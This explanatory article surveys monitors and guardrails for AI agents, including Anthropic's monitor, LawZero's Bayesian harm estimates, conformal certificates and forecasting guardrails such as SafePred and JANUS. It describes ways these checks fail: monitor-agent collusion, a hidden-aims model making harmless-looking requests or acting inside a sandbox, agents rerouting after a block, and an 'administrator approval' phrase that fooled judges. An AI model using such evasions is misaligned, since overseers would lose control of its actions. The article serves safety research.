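### Why laboratories rely on monitors

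The strongest argument for monitors is that, unlike the Bayesian bound, they don't depend on a true theory of how the world works. Developers instead need examples of bad behavior, and can measure how many of them a monitor catches.

In a two-week pilot by Anthropic and the safety organization Apollo Research, Apollo inserted artificial attacks into records of real coding sessions and reported the ones that a monitor missed. Anthropic then gave the monitor more context, such as whether a code repository was public. Apollo tested the new version partly on attacks that Anthropic had never seen. Across all the attacks, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%.

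People can also review what a monitor flags, since each flag points to a specific action. They are much less reliable when they have to review everything. In the trial that compared Anthropic's monitor with human reviewers, 1,053 paid testers each did a coding task with an agent and approved or rejected its commands. At some point, the experimenters replaced one command on the screen with a clearly dangerous one. Testers blocked it about 17% of the time when it appeared early in a session, and about 5% of the time when it appeared after 50 or more approval requests.

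The testers' judgment added almost nothing to the monitor's. The testers blocked only six of the 116 dangerous commands that the monitor let through, so using both would have raised the share caught from 89.0% to 89.6%. But the testers weren't working on their own projects, and might have been more careful if they had been.

Anthropic found a similar difference in real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested occurred in 6.3% of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with the monitor. This is weaker evidence than the trial because users chose the mode themselves, and those who chose manual approval may have been doing riskier work.

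When OpenAI trained an automatic code reviewer, it accepted a somewhat lower catch rate in exchange for fewer false alarms, reasoning that people bypass slow or noisy checks. Errors by Anthropic's monitor can now affect many people, because recent versions of Claude Code turn it on by default under every subscription plan, according to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026). Anthropic still advises people to personally review high-stakes changes to live systems.

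### When the monitor is weaker than the agent

A monitor that checks every action has to be fast and inexpensive to run, so developers often use a less capable model than the one doing the work. The agent may then take actions that the monitor can't interpret. Trębacz and colleagues found that more powerful models were better at spotting risks and working out what users wanted, yet their reviewer uses GPT-5.4 Thinking with little time to reason.

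Ray tested whether models notice who gave an instruction, a skill that monitors need. Each of 123 pairs contained the same action and instruction, but in one version the instruction came from the user and in the other from an untrusted source. A model that ignored the source would score 50%. A model with 0.5 billion parameters scored 50%, one with 3 billion scored 56%, and one with 7 billion scored 97%. But when Ray had 23 models rate the AgentDojo instructions, the larger ones weren't consistently better.

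A weak monitor can still stop attacks by blocking most of what an agent tries to do. Ray used the 3-billion-parameter model to monitor a slightly larger agent in 949 simulated sessions, each with a prompt-injection attempt. Successful attacks fell from 45 to four, but the monitor blocked 78% of the agent's tool calls, and the share of tasks completed fell from 25% to 18%. The blocking was most wasteful on a group of office tasks, where the monitor stopped 85% of calls although no attack had succeeded without it.

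Blocking an action can also lead the agent to do something else harmful. In a rerun of 389 of these sessions, the monitor prevented 34 attacks that had succeeded without it, but five others succeeded only when it was on. A developer has to test the monitor and agent together because scores on recorded actions don't measure how the agent responds to being blocked.

One reply to the objection is that checking an action is often easier than planning it. A monitor doesn't have to follow a long programming task to recognize that the agent shouldn't send passwords to an unknown website. Trębacz and colleagues add that the agent is under pressure to finish its task and may treat the need for approval as an obstacle, while the reviewer only has to decide whether the action should go ahead. This reply is most convincing for plainly dangerous actions, and less so when an action's effects are hidden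 or the harm depends on facts that neither model has, such as the state of the log archive.

Another reply is to use a monitor as capable as the agent. This should reduce misses caused by limited ability, but a similar model may share the agent's blind spots. Davies and Bearman also warn of collusion, in which the monitor helps the agent avoid detection. Trębacz and colleagues don't regard Auto-review as protection against a model that is hiding its aims. Such a model could make a request that looks harmless, or do damage inside the sandbox, where the reviewer doesn't check its actions.

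AI control protocols are designed for that possibility. They assume the model may be untrustworthy, so they limit what it can do, monitor its work, and have people or other models audit some of it. The limits reduce the damage from anything the monitor misses.

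## Does a harm probability say more than a classifier score?

A safety classifier already returns a number between 0 and 1, which a developer could call a probability of harm. If a Bayesian harm estimate were equivalent to that score, LawZero would be building a resource-intensive classifier. Part of the argument that they are equivalent comes from research on Bayesian methods.

### The case that they are the same

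Developers usually train classifiers with log loss, a penalty equal to the negative logarithm of the probability that the classifier gave to the correct label. Suppose 30% of a group of training examples carry the label "harmful", and the classifier can't tell the examples in the group apart. If it gives them all the score $q$, its average penalty is

$$-0.3 \ln q - 0.7 \ln(1-q)$$

If 30% of cases like this one are labeled harmful, the average log loss is 0.76 for a score of 0.1 and 0.69 for a score of 0.5. It is lowest, at 0.61, for a score of 0.3. Training with log loss therefore moves each score toward the real frequency of harmful labels. With unlimited data, a Bayesian estimate of the same label would normally converge to that frequency too.

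When data are scarce, the Bayesian average also depends on the prior, but ordinary training can reproduce this dependence. *Transformers Can Do Bayesian Inference* (2021) introduced prior-data fitted networks. To train one, developers draw a theory from the prior, use it to generate a small dataset, hide some of the outcomes and train the network to predict them from the rest. They repeat this with many theories. As *Position* (2025) explains, the usual classification loss is lowest when the network's answers equal the posterior predictive, which for harm is the average harm probability. The network does not need to list the theories or calculate their weights.

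The log-file example works the same way. Suppose a developer simulates thousands of offices, 90% of them with a working archive, and records what happens when an agent deletes the old logs. Among the offices whose newest archived file is three weeks old, about 30.5% of deletions cause harm. A classifier trained on these records would learn to return 30.5% for such offices, the same figure that the earlier calculation with two theories gave.

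This equivalence holds only if the label is harm itself and the classifier sees everything the Bayesian estimate uses. The training examples must also have the same proportions as in real use, and training must get close to the lowest possible loss. Existing classifiers often don't meet these conditions. If half the training examples are harmful but only 1 action in 10,000 is harmful in use, a score of 95% corresponds to a real probability of about 0.19%. *On Calibration of LLM-based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation* (2024) tested nine classifiers on 12 benchmarks and found them overconfident, with significant miscalibration under jailbreak attacks.

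A developer can correct much of this without a world model. Temperature scaling, for example, divides every score's log-odds by the same constant, chosen on separate data. This makes the probabilities more realistic but leaves the ranking of actions unchanged. Any lasting advantage of a Bayesian guardrail must therefore come from what its harm probability measures or from the information that comes with it.

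### Harmful labels and harmful outcomes

A classifier trained on raters' judgments estimates the chance that a rater would call an action harmful. Raters who see only the request to free up space and the command to delete old logs might object 5% of the time. The classifier would then return about 5% whether or not the archive works. LawZero wants its Predictor to estimate the probability of the harm itself.

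Ray found signs of this mismatch in a test of attacks on agents. The correct label depended on whether an instruction came from the user or from an attacker, but the models judging the instruction saw only the text. Models from seven vendors agreed with each other more than with the correct labels. Ray doesn't treat this as proof of the cause, since the models may share blind spots. But the result makes agreement among judges weak evidence that they are measuring the right thing.

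A classifier can learn from outcomes instead. The company could record whether anyone needed a deleted file within the next 90 days and use the answer as the label. But these labels arrive late, and a blocked deletion never produces one. Catastrophes are too rare to supply many examples, whereas a rater can label a disaster that has never happened. Outcome labels also reflect only recorded harm, so an agent that tampers with the records can corrupt the labels.

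A Bayesian guardrail faces the same difficulties, since Bengio and colleagues' 2024 bounds also depend on data about harm. LawZero's newer design might need fewer labels, because it would treat "someone needed these files" as a hidden fact and infer it from complaints, messages and other records. That would be an advantage, but it depends on the untested assumption that the network can separate what is true from what people say. Apart from this, the two kinds of guardrail predict different things because their labels differ, and either kind can use better labels.

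### Disagreement among theories

A single average can't distinguish an action that has a 2% risk of harm under every theory from one that is certain to do harm under a theory with 2% of the weight and safe under the rest. A classifier can't learn the difference from ordinary labels, because both kinds of action produce two harmful outcomes in 100. *Do you understand epistemic uncertainty?* (2025) makes the general point that a model trained on one outcome per input can estimate only its total uncertainty, and can't separate chance from ignorance without further assumptions about the data.

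Two outcomes per input are enough to separate a model's uncertainty about the true probability from randomness in the outcome itself. In *Experts Don't Cheat*, Johnson, Tarlow and colleagues (2024) train a model to predict pairs of independent responses to the same input, showing it the first response before it predicts the second. If the model's predicted probability is already correct, seeing the first response doesn't improve its prediction of the second. The more the model "cheats" by using the first response, the more uncertain it was about the true probability.

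Suppose a developer records the outcomes of two deletions from each of many offices. If each deletion independently has a 2% chance of doing harm, both do harm in 0.04% of offices. If 2% of offices have a broken archive and deletion always does harm there, both do harm in 2% of offices. In the second case, a classifier trained on the pairs would learn that one harmful deletion in an office makes another much more likely. Johnson and colleagues prove that a model that uses the first outcome to predict the second whenever this helps can supply valid confidence intervals for the true probability. They tested the method on ambiguous images, synthetic language and navigation, but not on harm. A simulator can produce pairs of outcomes by rerunning an action as often as needed, but in a real office the first deletion may destroy the only copy.

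An ensemble is easier to build. A developer trains several classifiers on different samples of the data and blocks if any of them gives a high score, which imitates the cautious bound. But the bound's theorem doesn't apply, because the classifiers aren't a complete set of theories with posterior weights, and they may all have learned the same mistake. *Pitfalls of Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification through Loss Minimisation* (2022) warns that most methods have settings that directly affect how much uncertainty they report, and that there is no true value to check the reported uncertainty against. The prior and the plausibility cutoff are such settings in the Bayesian bound.

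For now, only the 2024 bounds differ from a single classifier in taking disagreement into account, because the blocking rule in the newer design by Bengio and colleagues compares averages. That design could still report how much its answers vary across the explanations it samples.

### Comparison with doing nothing

LawZero's rule compares the probability of harm if the system releases an output with the probability of harm if the system withholds it. A classifier trained on past outcomes learns how often harm followed an action, which can be misleading if agents mostly take that action in situations that are already dangerous.

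For example, suppose a nearly full drive has a 10% chance of causing an outage if nobody deletes anything, and deletion reduces the total risk of harm to 4%. On a drive with plenty of space, the risk is 0.5% without deletion and 2% with it. If 90% of deletions happen on nearly full drives, harm follows 3.8% of deletions. If only 10% of the cases without deletion are on nearly full drives, harm follows 1.45% of those cases. In the records, deletion looks more than twice as dangerous as doing nothing, even though it cuts the risk by more than half on nearly full drives, where agents usually do it.

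A classifier that can see how full the drive is avoids this mistake. It could also produce two scores, one for allowing the action and one for blocking it. To train it reliably, a developer could block a random sample of borderline actions, allow the rest, and record what happens in both groups. That works for old log files, but nobody would run such an experiment on actions that might cause a catastrophe. For those, the comparison has to come from a model of cause and effect, so LawZero's approach adds the most there. The model could still be wrong, and there would be little data to correct it.

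### Reasons that people can check

LawZero's system would return the statements behind an estimate, so an employee would know what to check, which they couldn't learn from a score of 30.5% alone.

Language-model monitors can also write out their reasons, but the stated reason may not be what determined the verdict. A developer can tie the score to stated reasons by having a classifier first answer set questions, such as whether another copy exists and whether the user approved the deletion. Ordinary code then combines the answers into a score. People can check the answers, but this method misses any danger that nobody wrote a question for. LawZero's Explainer would propose new statements for each case, which a language model could also do. LawZero's distinctive claim is that training would penalize explanations that don't support the final probability.

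### The best possible trade-off

Ray uses a 1933 result by Jerzy Neyman and Egon Pearson to show that renaming a score can achieve little. For a fixed stream of proposed actions and a fixed set of facts that the guardrail sees about each one, every miss rate has a lowest possible false-block rate. No rule, ensemble or wrapper that uses the same facts can do better. The best rule blocks the actions whose visible facts are most common among harmful actions relative to harmless ones.

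Suppose a guardrail can sort commands only into red, amber and green:

| What the guardrail sees | Share of harmful actions | Share of harmless actions | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 60% | 5% | 12 |
| Amber | 30% | 15% | 2 |
| Green | 10% | 80% | 0.125 |

A guardrail that blocks only red commands misses 40% of harmful commands and blocks 5% of harmless ones. Blocking amber as well cuts the miss rate to 10% but raises the false-block rate to 20%. Blocking a random share of amber commands gives a miss rate between these two. If 1 command in 10,000 is harmful, a red command has about a 0.12% probability of harm. Replacing the label "red" with that probability doesn't change how commands are ranked, so the available trade-offs between misses and false blocks stay the same.

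A harm probability helps an operator decide when to block an action. If losing the records is 1,000 times as bad as keeping some old files for another day, the operator should block the deletion when the odds of harm exceed 1 in 1,000. An uncalibrated classifier score can't be used this way until someone measures how often harm occurs at each score.

More informative inputs can improve the trade-off between misses and false blocks. Suppose the guardrail also checks the archive for every amber command and finds that the newest file is stale in 90% of the harmful cases and 10% of the harmless ones. It can then block red commands and those amber commands for which the newest file is stale, which gives a miss rate of 13% and a false-block rate of 6.5%. Without the archive check, the same miss rate would require a false-block rate of 18.5%.

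In Ray's paired test of who gave an instruction, for instance, a judge that saw only the action could do no better than chance. But extra facts help only if the judge uses them well. The theorem guarantees only that the best possible rule does not get worse with more information. A particular model may do worse with a longer input, as Anthropic's monitor did when it received the agent's messages and tool results.

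A world model can therefore help by supplying facts the classifier didn't have, such as the state of the archive, or by identifying which fact is worth looking up. A forecast based only on the command and the conversation adds no new facts, but it may still help because real classifiers fall short of the best possible rule. For example, a language model may not notice that a script empties a folder until it works through the script line by line.

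### How blocking changes what comes next

The Neyman-Pearson result assumes that blocking one action doesn't change later proposals. Agents often break this assumption by trying another way to finish the task. If the guardrail blocks the log deletion, the agent might stop, or it might look for something else to delete.

Ray uses two imaginary agents to show why recorded actions can't reveal the difference. Both agents make a first proposal that may be harmful, and if the guardrail allows it, everything they do afterwards is harmless. If the guardrail blocks it, one agent stops and the other makes a new proposal that may also be harmful. Without a guardrail, the two agents produce identical records and scores. But a guardrail that must prevent all harm has to block the second agent twice, so it will stop more harmless actions on average, which no analysis of the original records could predict.

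In Ray's rerun of 389 sessions, the effect was stronger for a larger, 7-billion-parameter monitor. This monitor prevented 29 attacks, but 22 others succeeded only when it was on. Counting only the attacks it prevented would greatly overstate its usefulness.

Ray's rule for this situation is to block when

$$\lambda p - w(1-p) \ge \Gamma$$

Here $p$ is the probability that the current action is harmful, $\lambda$ is the weight given to harm, and $w$ is the cost of blocking a harmless action. $\Gamma$ is how much worse things are expected to go afterwards if the guardrail blocks the action instead of allowing it. A score for the current action can at best supply $p$, but estimating $\Gamma$ requires a model of how the agent reacts.

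A record of earlier blocks can supply part of that model. In a two-step example of Ray's, the agent makes a second proposal only if the guardrail blocks the first. The second proposal always gets the same score, but it is harmful 60% of the time after a high-scoring first proposal and 2% of the time after a low-scoring one. When total risk is limited to 5%, a guardrail that stores the first score blocks an average of 0.55 harmless proposals per session, compared with 0.86 for one that uses only the current score and the step number, and 1.14 for one with a single fixed threshold.

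In principle, LawZero's comparison would include the agent's reaction, because the probability of harm after withholding an output covers whatever happens next. A classifier can get some of the same information by taking the history of blocked actions as an input and learning from sessions in which the guardrail was on, but developers would have to collect new sessions whenever the agent or the guardrail changed substantially.

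### Certificates that need no world model

A developer can also get a statistical guarantee for an ordinary classifier. In the simplest version of the method, called conformal calibration, the developer collects examples of harmful actions, scores them with the classifier and uses the scores to set the blocking threshold. The examples must be exchangeable with future harmful actions, which means that no case differs systematically from the others because of its order or source. The method doesn't require calibrated classifier scores or a list of theories.

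With 99 harmful examples and a 5% target, the guardrail blocks any action that scores at least as high as the fifth-lowest example. A new harmful action is equally likely to take any place in a ranking of all 100, so its chance of scoring below the threshold is at most 5%. With only 18 examples, even the lowest score is too high a threshold to guarantee 5%, so the method blocks every action, which satisfies the guarantee but makes the agent useless.

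This happened in Ray's tests at a 5% target, where all 23 judges had to block everything because each calibration set contained too few harmful examples. At 10%, a threshold for Google's Gemma 2 model gave a miss rate of about 1% but blocked 78% of the harmless requests, because the certificate limits misses but not false blocks. Long tasks need more data. The simplest way to limit the risk over ten actions to 5% is to aim for 0.5% on each, which takes at least 199 harmful examples. Calibrating on whole sessions avoids dividing the target, but then the sessions must be exchangeable.

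Good calibration data can't compensate for a weak model. In *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?* (2026), the tested models got about 80% of answers wrong on one question-answering dataset, and conformal risk control couldn't certify any outputs there, even with a 20% error target.

Some hosted models return only "allow" or "block", which leaves no threshold to adjust. In *Risk-certified prompt optimization for LLM-as-a-judge guardrails*, Jawad, Landeau and colleagues (2026) choose among prompts for the judge instead. One of their methods generates a set of prompts, tests each on held-out attacks and calculates an upper limit on its miss rate. It keeps only prompts whose limit is below the target, then chooses the one that blocks the fewest harmless requests. If no prompt qualifies, it returns none.

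The limit must account for the chance that one of many prompts looks good by luck. A single prompt must catch at least 59 attacks without a miss for the developer to certify a miss rate below 5% with 95% confidence. If the developer tries 20 prompts, the simplest correction raises that minimum to 117. Jawad and colleagues report that the selected prompts consistently met their targets on new test data from four datasets.

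An overall certificate can also hide a serious weakness. *Beyond Aggregate Risk* (Rahman, Rahman and colleagues, 2026) examines the separate fields of an agent's tool calls, such as an email's text and its recipient. In one benchmark, a guardrail with a 10% limit on violations across all fields had an overall violation rate of 2.9%, but it let through every attack on the fields that determine where an action goes, such as the recipient or the payment account. The overall rate stayed under the limit because those fields were rare compared with the harmless ones.

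Rahman and colleagues fix this by setting a separate threshold for each kind of field, but each kind then needs enough examples of its own. With $n$ examples, the lowest rate the method can certify is $1/(n+1)$. Passwords and other credentials appeared so rarely that this limit averaged between 6.7% and 63.6%, depending on the model, far above the 1% target. The method therefore has to pool them with other high-risk fields. A Bayesian guardrail could still give a separate estimate for a kind of field with no examples, but that estimate would come mostly from the prior.

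Attackers can break the exchangeability assumption. Ray took harmful instructions and added a short phrase claiming an administrator's approval, without changing what the instructions asked for. At a fixed threshold, this raised the miss rate of eight of 11 judges by 20 to 60 percentage points. The effect on the other three was unclear. A certificate based on ordinary examples wouldn't cover such an attack unless the developer had also established how much an attacker could raise the miss rate.

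Agents that learn or react during use cause a similar problem. *Conformal Selective Acting* (Khosravi, 2026) proposes a certificate that stays valid throughout the stream of data from such an agent by tracking the evidence for each possible threshold. It uses the same kind of argument as Bengio's bound for data that the agent influences, but applies it to a model's error rate instead of the posterior of a true theory. Khosravi designed the certificate for models trained on tasks with checkable answers. Harm is often harder to check. For example, the loss of the only copy of a log file might go unnoticed until the auditors ask for the file.

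## Tests of guardrails that predict consequences

Several research groups have built guardrails that forecast an action's consequences before deciding whether to allow it, so there is now some evidence on whether forecasting helps. Most of these systems prompt or fine-tune a language model to describe the likely outcome and then judge it. They don't compute a posterior, and their risk scores aren't necessarily calibrated. Experiments on them therefore can't confirm or refute LawZero's Bayesian design, but they do test one of its assumptions, that better information about consequences leads to safer actions.

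### Forecasts written by a language model

*SafePred* (Chen, Liao and colleagues, 2026) describes a guardrail for agents that operate a computer through its screen. In one of its examples of delayed harm, an agent cleans up logs and leaves later audits with nothing to trace. In another, an agent upgrades the computer's main Python installation to run one project and breaks the system services that relied on the old version.

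SafePred uses a language model to turn written safety documents into a list of policies. At each step, the model receives the state of the screen, the proposed action, the task, the agent's plan and up to seven recent steps. It predicts the short-term changes to the screen and the action's long-term effects on the rest of the task, including any that are irreversible. It doesn't simulate the steps in between, because Chen and colleagues consider long simulations unreliable. The model then lists the policies that the action would violate, and SafePred converts the list into a risk score. If the score is above a threshold, SafePred blocks the action, explains the predicted problem to the agent and has it revise its plan.

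Chen and colleagues tested SafePred with GPT-4o as the agent and Qwen3-Max as the forecaster. They used 100 desktop tasks from the OS-Harm benchmark, covering prompt injection and the agent's own misbehavior. With SafePred, the agent complied with the policies in 99% of these tasks, up from 87% without a guardrail, and completed 35%, up from 22%. On WASP, which plants malicious instructions in web pages, compliance rose from 54.8% to 97.6%, and completion from 63.1% to 97.6%. HarmonyGuard, which checks actions without forecasting, reached about 93% compliance on both benchmarks. SafePred's policies came from the papers that introduced the two benchmarks, so they were written with those harms in mind.

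Forecasting should help most with delayed harm, but there is little evidence that it does. Chen and colleagues classed 44 of the OS-Harm tasks as long-term risks. The agent complied on 41 of them without a guardrail and on all 44 with SafePred. It also complied on all 44 with a generic safety prompt, but then completed only one task. The paper reports that the agent completed 35% of these long-term tasks with SafePred, but that is the rate for all 100 tasks. Since 24 of those 35 completed tasks were short-term, the agent completed 11 of the 44 long-term tasks with SafePred, compared with 10 without a guardrail.

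In a separate comparison, several guardrails labeled each step of recorded WASP runs as safe or unsafe. SafePred was right 90.6% of the time, compared with 89.4% for gpt-oss-safeguard-20b, a classifier that applies a written policy without forecasting. But SafePred wrongly flagged 4.5% of the safe steps, and the classifier only 2.5%. SafePred's higher accuracy therefore comes from missing fewer unsafe steps, and it would disappear if unsafe steps were rare. With one unsafe step in 10,000, SafePred would be about 95.5% accurate and the classifier about 97.5%. The comparison is also weak evidence about delayed harm, since Chen and colleagues count all the WASP attacks as short-term risks.

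SafePred did much worse when another group ran it on four different benchmarks. *DreamGuard* (Lin, Yu et al., 2026) reports that it flagged between 15% and 38% of unsafe runs and took 7 to 19 seconds per check. On a live agent, it raised the share of unsafe cases handled safely from 19% to 42% but cut the share of harmless tasks completed from 94% to 67%. Lin and colleagues were testing a competing guardrail of their own, and may not have set up SafePred as well as its developers would. Still, the gap suggests that the original results depended on the benchmarks or on policies suited to them.

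### Optional advice and enforced checks

A guardrail can give the agent a forecast as advice or use it to block actions. In *Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026) compared both arrangements with an agent that had no forecasts. In the optional arrangement, the agent could request a forecast and was free to ignore it. In the enforced arrangement, which resembles SafePred, a gate obtained a forecast for each eligible action, blocked the action if the predicted risk was too high, and checked whatever the agent proposed instead.

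Four models acted as the agent, and in the main comparison each also wrote its own forecasts. They worked in two environments, HarnessAudit and IS-Bench. HarnessAudit has digital workflows with limits on which tools and information an agent may use. Its adherence score, out of 100, falls when the agent oversteps those limits. IS-Bench has simulated household tasks. Its main safety measure here is confirmed safe success, the percentage of tasks that the agent completed and that passed the safety checks.

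| Acting model | Adherence, no forecast | Adherence, optional | Adherence, enforced | Safe success, no forecast | Safe success, optional | Safe success, enforced |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 76.8 | 73.4 | 85.1 | 23.0% | 24.2% | 22.4% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 69.5 | 70.1 | 72.2 | 20.4% | 20.0% | 33.0% |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 64.4 | 62.5 | 74.5 | 28.3% | 28.9% | 21.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 72.5 | 75.1 | 78.3 | 27.5% | 22.0% | 26.0% |

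Enforcing forecasts raised adherence for all four models on the digital workflows. Task completion scores fell by 8.4 points for GLM and 4.7 for Terra, and changed little for the other two. On the household tasks, enforcement raised confirmed safe success by more than 12 points for Gemini and lowered it for the other three models, though only GLM's drop was large.

The smaller differences may be noise. Terra never requested a forecast in the household tasks, yet its safe success was 5.5 points lower when forecasts were optional than when there were none. Either the availability of a forecasting tool changed its behavior, or the measure varies by several points from run to run. Qwen's adherence score with no forecasts also ranged from 76.8 to 78.8 across three baselines. There is still fairly good evidence that enforcement helped on the digital workflows, at least for Qwen, GLM and Terra,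 but it had no consistent effect in the household tasks.

When Gemini or DeepSeek-V4-Flash wrote the forecasts for Qwen instead, optional advice again lowered Qwen's adherence and enforcement raised it, by about three to four points.

Optional advice did little partly because the agents seldom asked for it. They requested a forecast in 25% to 47% of the digital workflows and at most 16% of the household tasks. In the digital workflows, the agents changed their next action after about nine in ten consultations, but the recorded rate of correcting an unsafe action to a safe one never exceeded 20%. Some agents treated a forecast of zero risk as approval for actions they had already prepared. In one case, an agent asked about a compliance report it was about to file, received a risk score of zero and filed it. The benchmark's evaluator recorded an access violation.

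Enforcement also raised average token use per digital workflow from 135,000 without forecasts to 850,000, or about 6.3 times as many. On household tasks, it used about 3.2 times as many. Token use rises because each check sends the policies and the history to the forecaster again, and each blocked action leads to a new proposal and another check. On OS-Harm, SafePred used only about 1.9 times as many tokens as the unguarded agent. Anthropic's probe-based classifiers, which don't forecast, add roughly 1% to the compute needed to run a model.

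### Forecasting several steps ahead

Zhao and colleagues tested the forecasts by giving seven models the first part of a recorded run and asking whether a particular later action would be risky. The questions covered up to six actions in the digital workflows and three in the household tasks, counting the one the agent was about to take. Some forecasters answered directly, and others first predicted the intermediate steps.

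Several models caught a much smaller share of the risky actions beyond the first step, even when their overall accuracy barely changed. Accuracy can hide this decline because most actions are harmless, so a forecaster that never gave a warning would still score well. Qwen-AgentWorld, a model trained to simulate the environments that agents work in, kept a fairly steady detection rate when it answered directly, though. Predicting the intermediate steps didn't reliably help. For Qwen3.5-27B with the full task rules, it improved accuracy six actions ahead, but the model caught fewer of the risks.

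Some of this decline is unavoidable, because the forecaster must predict the agent's actions as well as their consequences. If an agent has a 30% chance of publishing a private document three steps from now, the best forecast is 30%. But the experiment required a yes or no answer and compared it with the one recorded continuation, so a sensible "no" would count as a miss 30% of the time. The results therefore show that these models are poor at detecting distant risks, but they don't test whether a model could give calibrated probabilities for them.

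Weak long-range forecasts matter less if the guardrail checks every action, because it can still block the dangerous step when the agent proposes it. They matter more when the early action is irreversible or starts something that the agent doesn't control. If the office agent moves the logs to a temporary folder that another program empties every night, the guardrail can't block the deletion because the agent never proposes it.

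### Whether the content of the forecast matters

An enforced guardrail might make an agent safer just by interrupting it. To test this, Zhao and colleagues altered the forecasts in the digital workflows. In different versions, they replaced the explanation with unrelated text about folders and documents, deleted it, garbled its key words, or substituted filler of the same length. In another, they reversed the risk judgment, so the gate blocked actions the forecaster rated safe and allowed those it rated risky. Finally, they replaced the forecast with the real outcome of running the action in a sandboxed copy of the environment.

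| Feedback to Qwen3.5-27B | Safety adherence | Task completion |
|---|---|---|
| No forecast | 76.8 | 83.6 |
| Normal forecast | 85.1 | 82.4 |
| Unrelated explanation | 88.6 | 71.9 |
| Reversed forecast | 90.1 | 13.7 |
| Sandbox outcome | 84.7 | 78.3 |

Zhao and colleagues conclude that safety gains can persist when forecasts are corrupted, so the gains need not come from the agent using a forecast's content. This is right about the explanation, but the four versions in which the explanation was deleted, garbled, or replaced with filler or unrelated text kept the original risk judgment, and the gate still used that judgment to decide what to block. Those versions therefore don't show that the forecast was useless. For Qwen, the judgment seems to have been enough to keep adherence high, while the explanation helped the agent find an acceptable way to finish the task.

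Reversing the forecast changed the judgment and produced the highest adherence of all. This is probably because forecasters consider most actions safe, so reversing their verdicts blocks nearly everything, and an agent that does almost nothing breaks few rules. With Gemini, the reversed forecast gave a perfect adherence score of 100 and a completion score of 4.7. Adherence alone is therefore a poor measure of whether a guardrail can recognize harm. A useful additional control would block actions at random, at the same rate as the normal forecasts. If the normal forecasts still produced better adherence, the difference would have to come from their content.

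Unrelated, deleted or garbled explanations raised GLM's adherence, as with Qwen, but lowered Gemini's. Compared with normal forecasts, sandbox outcomes made little difference to adherence for Qwen or GLM, but they raised Gemini's from 72.2 to 82.4 and slightly increased its completion. Inaccurate forecasts had apparently limited Gemini's adherence, so a better world model could improve it. All three agents still committed some violations with sandbox outcomes, because the sandbox tests one action at a time and the agent can go wrong later.

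In one household case, a correct warning failed to prevent harm. An agent was about to pour water from a kettle into a mug beside a live power strip. The gate blocked the action, and the forecaster recommended switching off the strip first. The agent tried, but that strip couldn't be switched off in the simulator. When the agent proposed pouring again, the forecaster scored the risk at 0.45, even though its forecast still described the strip as live. The gate's threshold was 0.7, so it allowed the pour, which failed the safety check. No sensible operator would accept a 45% chance of an electrical accident, so the threshold made sense only as a cutoff on an arbitrary scale.

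### Training a model to use its forecasts

The agents in those experiments had no special training in using forecasts. In *JANUS*, Xiong, Hao and colleagues (2026) trained a guardrail model called Vanguard to summarize where an unfinished run is heading, then use that summary to judge whether the run is safe. They trained it on about 75,000 partial runs from simulated tasks, for which GPT-5.5 wrote labels and summaries of what came next. Forecasts earned rewards both for matching the recorded continuation and for leading to a correct verdict. Weighting the two rewards equally worked best.

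Xiong and colleagues tested Vanguard and six other defenses on four benchmarks. On average, attacks succeeded 7.1% of the time with Vanguard, 23.0% with the other defenses and 39.7% with no guardrail. Only one benchmark also measured the agent's performance on ordinary work, and Vanguard didn't reduce it.

Xiong and colleagues also removed parts of the system to see what the forecasts contributed. These are the results on LPS-Bench, which tests whether computer-using agents notice risks while planning:

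| Version of Vanguard | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| Full system | 7.5% |
| No forecast at run time | 16.3% |
| No forecasting at all | 21.1% |
| Forecasts rewarded only for accuracy | 19.5% |
| Summary of the actual future | 5.3% |

The full system did almost as well as one that received a summary of what actually happened next, so its forecasts contained most of the useful information. But when training rewarded forecasts only for accuracy, they helped little more than having no forecast. This fits Zhao and colleagues' finding that a warning doesn't automatically lead to a safer decision. The 16.3% figure may exaggerate the value of having a forecast at run time, because Vanguard was trained to make its judgments with one.

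Lin and colleagues found that their guardrail, DreamGuard, benefits from prediction without generating any text. A language model converts the task and the agent's observations and actions into numbers. A small recurrent network keeps a running summary of these numbers, predicts how the summary will change after the proposed action, and scores the risk from that prediction. A check takes about 25 milliseconds, so prediction doesn't have to take as long as it did in Zhao and colleagues' experiments.

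When Lin and colleagues removed the prediction step and scored the current summary instead, DreamGuard caught about the same share of unsafe runs, 76% compared with 77%. But its false alarm rate on harmless runs rose from 9.8% to 25.4%. In this case, predicting one step ahead mainly helped the guardrail recognize harmless behavior.

DreamGuard's advantage was smaller in live use. It handled 35 of 48 unsafe cases safely, compared with 32 for TS-Guard, a trained monitor that doesn't forecast, and the agent completed 90% of the harmless tasks with either one. Lin and colleagues chose DreamGuard's thresholds using harmless runs from one benchmark. With those thresholds, it raised false alarms on 3.7% of new harmless runs from that benchmark and 29.4% of harmless runs from AgentDojo.

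### Calculating the chance of reaching an unsafe state

*ProbGuard* (Wang, Poskitt and colleagues, 2025), originally called Pro2Guard, is the closest of these systems to the Bayesian proposal. It calculates risk from records of an agent's past behavior. An expert first chooses a few yes-or-no conditions that matter for safety. For a household robot, these might be whether the stove is on, whether the robot is in the kitchen and whether it has been away too long. Each possible combination of answers is a state. ProbGuard counts how often the robot moved from one state to another in recorded runs and uses the counts to estimate the probability of each move. The result is a Markov chain, a model in which the probability of the next state depends only on the current state.

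From the chain, ProbGuard calculates the probability of ever reaching an unsafe state. Suppose the stove is on and the robot is out of the kitchen. At each step, there is a 5% chance that it stays away past the time limit, a 20% chance that it returns and a 75% chance that nothing changes. If returning ends the danger, the probability $p$ of eventual harm satisfies

$$p = 0.05 + 0.75p$$

which gives $p = 0.05/0.25 = 20\%$. The chance of staying safe is 80%, so a monitor that requires 90% would intervene now, before the robot has broken any rule.

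In simulated household tasks, the unmonitored agent behaved unsafely in 40.6% of runs and completed 59.4%. With a 90% safety requirement, stopping the agent at each warning cut unsafe behavior to 2.6% but left only 10.4% of tasks complete. Using the same forecasts to warn the agent and let it reconsider gave a better balance, with unsafe behavior in 14.1% of runs and 47.7% of tasks completed.

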